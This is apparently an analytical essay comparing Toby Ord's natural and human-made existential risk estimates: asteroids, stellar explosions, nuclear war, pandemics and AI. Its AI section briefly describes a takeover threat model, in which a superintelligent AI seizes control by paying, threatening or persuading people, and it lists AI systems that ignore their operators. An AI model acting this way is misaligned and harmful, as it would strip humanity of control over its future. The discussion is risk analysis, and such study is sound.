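If every impact by a comet over 10 kilometres were existential, comets would contribute about 0.67 in a million. Smaller asteroids could account for the rest of Ord's 1 in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that impacts large enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once in 15 million years, or 1 in 150,000 per century. If astronomers have already ruled out 95% of that risk, about 0.33 in a million remains.

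Ord doesn't give this breakdown, but under it his estimate reaches 1 in a million only if every one of these impacts is existential. The unrounded figure could be as low as 0.32 in a million, but even that would require about a third of them to be existential. It is odd to be so pessimistic about impacts while giving humanity a 98% chance of surviving a super-eruption, although these impacts are much more violent.

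*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* reports that in 2022 the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's estimate. Salotti estimated only the risk of extinction, and he expects some people to survive even an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Ord also includes permanent collapse, which a smaller and more common impact might cause.

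Measurements put an upper limit on the risk from asteroids and comets. *The Precipice* gives the chance of an asteroid over 1 kilometre hitting Earth in the next century as about 1 in 120,000, or roughly 1 in 100,000 with comets included. Even if every such impact permanently ended civilisation, the risk would be only ten times higher than Ord's estimate and ten times lower than his estimate for supervolcanoes.

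We could find a dangerous object and still be unable to stop it. A body 10 kilometres across has about 1,000 times the mass of one 1 kilometre across, so it is about 1,000 times harder to deflect. Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on objects big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. The hundredfold reduction for large asteroids comes from learning that none will hit this century, and it offers no protection against a large comet. Early warning could still give people time to store food or develop substitutes for crops.

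### Stellar explosions

A supernova, the explosion of a star, could harm the Earth from up to about 30 light-years away. Its radiation would produce nitrogen oxides in the atmosphere, which destroy ozone and so let in more ultraviolet light. A gamma-ray burst, which comes from a rare type of supernova or a collision between two neutron stars, releases a similar amount of energy in two narrow beams and can do this kind of damage from much further away.

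In *The Precipice*, Ord reports the chance per century of an explosion close enough to destroy 30% of the ozone layer as about 1 in 5 million for supernovae and 1 in 2.5 million for gamma-ray bursts, or about 1 in 1.7 million combined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list somewhat higher frequencies of one dangerous supernova per 100 million years and one gamma-ray burst per 170 million years, or about 1 in 630,000 per century combined.

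A burst with narrower beams gives a lethal dose to a larger volume of space. By the inverse-square law, squeezing the same energy into a hundredth of the sky makes it lethal ten times further out, so the lethal volume is ten times larger. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the volume is the same either way, and that beam width therefore doesn't matter. His conclusion still holds if astronomers start from the bursts they see, since those are the ones that point at the Earth.

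To get from 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in a billion, Ord needs to reduce the risk by a further factor of about 600. Part of this reduction comes from the observation that no nearby star seems close to exploding. But astronomers can't entirely rule out a gamma-ray burst, so most of it has to come from humanity's chance of surviving. Ord thinks the mechanism "doesn't sound that plausible" as a cause of extinction. People could stay indoors or wear protective clothing, and automated tractors could do much of the farming.

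These measures protect people better than they protect crops and wild plants. But the geological record gives some support for a reduction. At the frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list, about eight or nine such explosions would have affected the Earth in the past 541 million years. Only five very large mass extinctions happened in that period, and volcanoes or an asteroid are the leading explanations for several of them. Most of the explosions therefore can't have caused extinctions on that scale, though the record gives no evidence for a figure as low as 1 in 600.

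Baum takes a much darker view of stellar explosions. He describes them as destroying most or all life across a large part of the galaxy, and thinks that protection would take engineering on an astronomical scale. That may be true of the very closest explosions, but a 30% loss of ozone is far less severe. Even without any reduction for the chance that humanity survives, Ord's estimate for stellar explosions would rise only to about 1 in 1.7 million, less than 1% of his estimate for supervolcanoes.

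## Why human-made risks, and AI above all, get much higher numbers

Ord's estimate for human-made risk, 1 in 6, is more than 1,600 times his estimate for natural risk. His figure for unaligned AI alone, 1 in 10, is 1,000 times the natural total.

Some of the gap comes from the survival argument, which lowers estimates of natural risk but not estimates of new risks. Ord explained this to Wiblin and colleagues using asteroids. Someone who knows only how violent impacts are might think they could plausibly end humanity. Learning that people have lasted 2,000 centuries should lower that estimate sharply. A new technology has no such record to correct first impressions of its risk. Ord added that this "doesn't show that the anthropogenic [human-made] risks are high", so high estimates need separate arguments.

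The long record also offers a little evidence about new dangers. Humans lived through the end of the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago, when environments changed radically across the globe. That suggests some resilience to climate change, though Ord noted that past temperatures varied between today's levels and colder ones, not hotter ones. If humans survived asteroids only because large ones rarely hit, that survival doesn't suggest they would survive a nuclear war.

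### The effect of a short record

Baum shows how much the length of a record matters by applying his 1/(3n) rule to both natural and human-made risks. For 200,000 years without extinction, the rule gives about 2 in a million per year. For the 77 years that nuclear weapons had existed when he wrote, it gives about 4 in 1,000 per year.

The second figure is about 2,600 times the first, which is the ratio of 200,000 to 77. The only fact about nuclear weapons in the calculation is their age, so the rule would give the same 4 in 1,000 for any other invention from 1945, however harmless. Over a century, that risk compounds to about 35%, which is 350 times Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

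Ord put nuclear war and climate change at only 1 in 1,000 each, although both are recent. Together with other environmental damage, they come to about 3 in 1,000, or 30 times his natural total. The rest of the gap between his natural and human-made totals comes from AI, engineered pandemics and his two categories for other and unforeseen human-made risks.

### Nuclear war

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer some positive evidence that human-made risk is higher. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy thought that the chance of a nuclear war was between a third and a half. They suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction through nuclear winter. Taking the lower of Kennedy's odds, the chance of extinction that year was:

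1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3,000

This is more than four times their most cautious bound on natural extinction, 1 in 14,000 per year.

However, this compares one of the most dangerous years in history with a long-run average. If a century contained one such crisis and no other nuclear danger, its total nuclear risk would still be 1 in 3,000. That is about three times Ord's estimate of total natural risk but far below the cautious bound, which comes to 1 in 145 over a century.

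Ord's estimate of nuclear risk uses different inputs. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Together these give a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the 2% were 0.1%, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, half his estimate for all natural risks. With a 5% chance of war, nuclear risk exceeds natural risk only if the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential is above 0.2%.

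Nobody has data on that fraction. Ord said that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't suggest it would cause extinction, although the astronomer Carl Sagan had thought it could. Ord found it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, for example, which is an unlikely target and has plenty of coast for fishing.

His 2% is 20 times the assumption in the Kennedy example, partly because it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. He also worried about much larger future arsenals and about effects that nobody has modelled, since scientists didn't propose nuclear winter until 38 years after the first nuclear weapons. These are reasonable grounds for rating nuclear war as riskier than natural hazards, but they don't show that it is ten times riskier.

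### Natural pandemics and the blurred line

Natural pandemics are the hardest case for Ord's division between natural and human-made risks. He excludes them from his total for natural risk but gives them the same estimate, 1 in 10,000 per century.

He told Wiblin and colleagues that modern life may help diseases to start and spread, but that people are also safer because they now understand germs, have antibiotics and quarantine, and live in many more places. He found the balance hard to judge but concluded that the risk was still "somewhere in the ballpark" of natural risk. So he uses the survival record to set the figure after saying that it doesn't quite apply. That works if modern conditions have changed the risk only modestly, which is the point in dispute.

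Baum recounts David Manheim's 2018 argument that researchers had underestimated natural pandemic risk. A larger population has more points of contact with wildlife, and diseases can jump to humans in factory farms. In the past, a lethal disease might have killed one isolated group and left no clear archaeological trace, but the same disease could now spread worldwide. Baum concludes that humanity's survival so far is compatible with even a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics.

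Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how the survival record can still be used to test such claims. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by more than 14, using their most cautious bound, or by more than 870, using their bound for the genus *Homo*. A more moderate claim, such as a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century (ten times Ord's figure), requires no increase, because it is below the bound of 1 in 870 per century for *Homo sapiens*.

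More recent data don't settle the question either. Baum cites an estimate that a pandemic killing at least 0.1% of the world's population has a 1.6% chance each year. That is about 1.6 such pandemics per century, so Ord's figure implies that roughly 1 in 16,000 of them would be existential. COVID-19 passed the threshold without threatening civilisation, but we can't tell from one case whether the rate is 1 in 16,000 or 1 in 1,000.

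Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher, at 1 in 30, mainly because people could cause one deliberately. Natural selection favours diseases that spread, and they kill their hosts only when doing so helps them spread or makes no difference. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could design a disease to kill. Ord guessed that more of the risk this century comes from individuals and small groups than from states, because biotechnology is becoming easier to use. He said students could work with some new techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, about a year after the breakthrough. If a hundred times as many people gain the ability to cause a catastrophe, the rarity of past attempts becomes a poor guide to future risk.

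The distinction between natural and human-made risks is also unclear outside disease. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space struck the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some kind of military reaction. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with a US missile-warning system in Alaska, and American forces suspected Soviet jamming. A nuclear war that began this way would have a natural trigger but be fought with human-made weapons. Baum suggests that researchers might do better to abandon the distinction, since human activity affects the harm from every natural hazard he surveys except stellar explosions.

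He may be right about managing risks, because stored food helps after a war as well as after an eruption. But Ord needs the line between natural and human-made risks only to mark where the survival argument applies. It works well enough for that, as long as nobody treats the fact that a risk is human-made as evidence that it is large.

### How Ord reached 1 in 10 for AI

Ord's AI estimate is the product of two judgements:

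50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century × 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future = 10%

The calculation rests on an analogy with other species. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens on Earth because they are more intelligent and better able to communicate and work together. An AI system with greater abilities could take over that position. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it wouldn't need robots to do so, because it could pay, threaten or persuade people, much as Hitler and Stalin gained power through other people.

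He based the 50% partly on surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave about that answer. For the 20%, he relied on the difficulty of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue goals that people want. Alignment researchers were finding it extremely hard and weren't very hopeful. This evidence is expert opinion about a technology that didn't yet exist, which is much weaker than a count of asteroids.

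Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that clear danger might stop people from building such a system. Ord replied that countries had built nuclear weapons despite the danger, and that the arguments about AI would probably stay uncertain. Some developers will think the risk is 50% and others 2%, and those with the lowest estimates are most likely to go ahead.

Koehler also noticed that Ord's estimates are higher for risks with less precedent. Ord agreed, and explained that his figure is an average over a wide range of possible risk levels. Suppose someone is 80% sure that advanced AI is safe but gives a 20% chance to arguments that imply a 50% risk. Their overall estimate is 10%, even though they think AI is probably safe. Better evidence could greatly raise or lower such an estimate.

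This reasoning is sound only if the weight on the dangerous possibilities has some basis. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows little about volcanoes and is asked how likely a huge Yellowstone eruption is within 50 years. Not wanting to seem overconfident, he says 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance about AI could inflate estimates in the same way. Ord has more than ignorance to go on, because he can point to a mechanism and an unsolved technical problem, but neither yields a number.

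Ord did not insist on his exact figure for AI risk. He said an estimate of 2% was "just not all that different" from his, and 2% would still be 200 times his total for natural risks. If the 50% is right, AI risk falls to 1 in 10,000 only if the chance of losing control is 1 in 5,000. Putting the chance that low would take a great deal of confidence in a technology whose design nobody yet knows. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that AI risk is higher than natural risk than to defend a figure for how much higher.

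### What the AI figure covers

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird asks which kinds of AI catastrophe the 1 in 10 includes. He lists five possibilities:

- AI systems that don't try to follow their operators' instructions or values
- systems that try to, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve their operators against the interests of everyone else
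- systems that pursue the values people think they have, when those values are mistaken
- systems that cause danger as a side effect, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers

In *The Precipice*, Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, which belongs mainly to the first group. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to AI, but doesn't say whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI could be higher than his figure, although his row for other human-made risks, which covers dystopias, may include some of the missing risk.

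Ord's estimate for AI includes outcomes in which people survive. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI system that went badly wrong might well keep people alive, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. They would still have lost control of their future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. This makes the AI estimate even harder to compare with the evidence on natural risk, which is almost entirely about extinction.

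### Changes since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his figures for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or AI had "moved that far". He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had not clearly risen or fallen.

He thought some changes in AI had lowered the risk and others had raised it. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to beat an opponent and had no information about human values. Language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, had since replaced them, so the problem was no longer giving AI systems information about ethics but getting them to be guided by it. Language models also aren't inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in 2020 no longer applied directly, though he expected people to build agents out of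 them. He was encouraged by governments' new interest in AI safety and alarmed by the race between the largest technology companies.

Ord also suggested that language models might level off near the ability of the best humans in each field, because they learn from human text. He thought that going further might require a new approach, and that progress might then be slower. Even at that level, they could know more subjects than any person and write faster.

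Ord gave no new values for his 50% or his 20%, but he reported growing alarm among experts. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems, expressed deep concern about the technology. Later that month they signed a public statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority. The statement includes no probability to compare with Ord's 1 in 10.

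### Whether ranking exaggerates the top risk

A statistical effect called the optimizer's curse could make the contrast look larger than it is. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, overestimates tend to rank near the top, so the highest estimate is likely to be too high even if the errors are as often low as high.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulated this for existential risks. The model has 100 threats, and each true probability is at least 1 in 10 million. Higher values follow a power law, under which threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. An imaginary researcher then estimates each one with a random error, landing within a factor of 100 of the truth about 68% of the time. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat was about 60,000 times too high. With only ten threats, the median fell to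 about 1,000.

One reader, dan.pandori, thought the model gave the true risks too little variation and the errors too much. When titotal reran it with more variation in the risks and smaller errors, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another reader, Jack_S, replied that the model leaves out learning from evidence and practically rules out high-probability threats from the start.

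The arithmetic supports Jack_S. Under the model's power law, the chance that a given threat has a true probability of 10% or more is 1 in a million. Even with 100 threats, there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them is as dangerous as Ord thinks AI is. Someone who already believed this should distrust an estimate of 10%, but the model is not evidence for it. If the true risk were 10%, an estimate could be at most ten times too high, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

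The direction of the bias is more convincing than the factor of 50,000, and it matters for the comparison with natural risk. In another simulation, titotal made half the threats "speculative", with errors typically ten times larger than for the "grounded" half. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was really about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. AI is a speculative threat in this sense and asteroids are a grounded one, so a ranking that includes both will tend to place AI too high.

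It is harder to say how much this affected Ord. Many groups rank AI among the biggest risks, which wouldn't happen if their errors were random and independent. titotal explains this by saying that the groups influenced one another, and that people who worried about AI early shaped the community in which Ord worked. Jack_S answered that people from different backgrounds, including Hinton and Bengio, had reached similar views on the merits of the arguments. Both accounts could be partly true.

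### Other people's forecasts

Other forecasts also put AI well above natural hazards, though usually by less than Ord does. Aird describes the AI figure from the 2008 conference survey as roughly similar to Ord's, which would make the risk from AI something like a hundred times the survey's 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. titotal quotes its 2023 results for the chance of extinction by 2100, along with those from a separate survey of college graduates:

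| Group | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The superforecasters' AI figure is 38 times Ord's natural total, and the experts' figure is 300 times that total. These ratios somewhat understate the gap, because the AI figures cover only extinction while Ord's natural total also includes permanent collapse. Debate did little to narrow the disagreement among the tournament's participants, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

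The graduates' answers are a reason to be cautious about all such estimates. One version of the question asked for a percentage. The other asked for odds as "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and its median for AI was 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The lower answers can't be a considered view of natural risk, since 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is less than a tenth of the rate of the five great mass extinctions. But the percentage format, which experts and superforecasters also used, may push answers up, because few people ever write a chance as 0.0001%.
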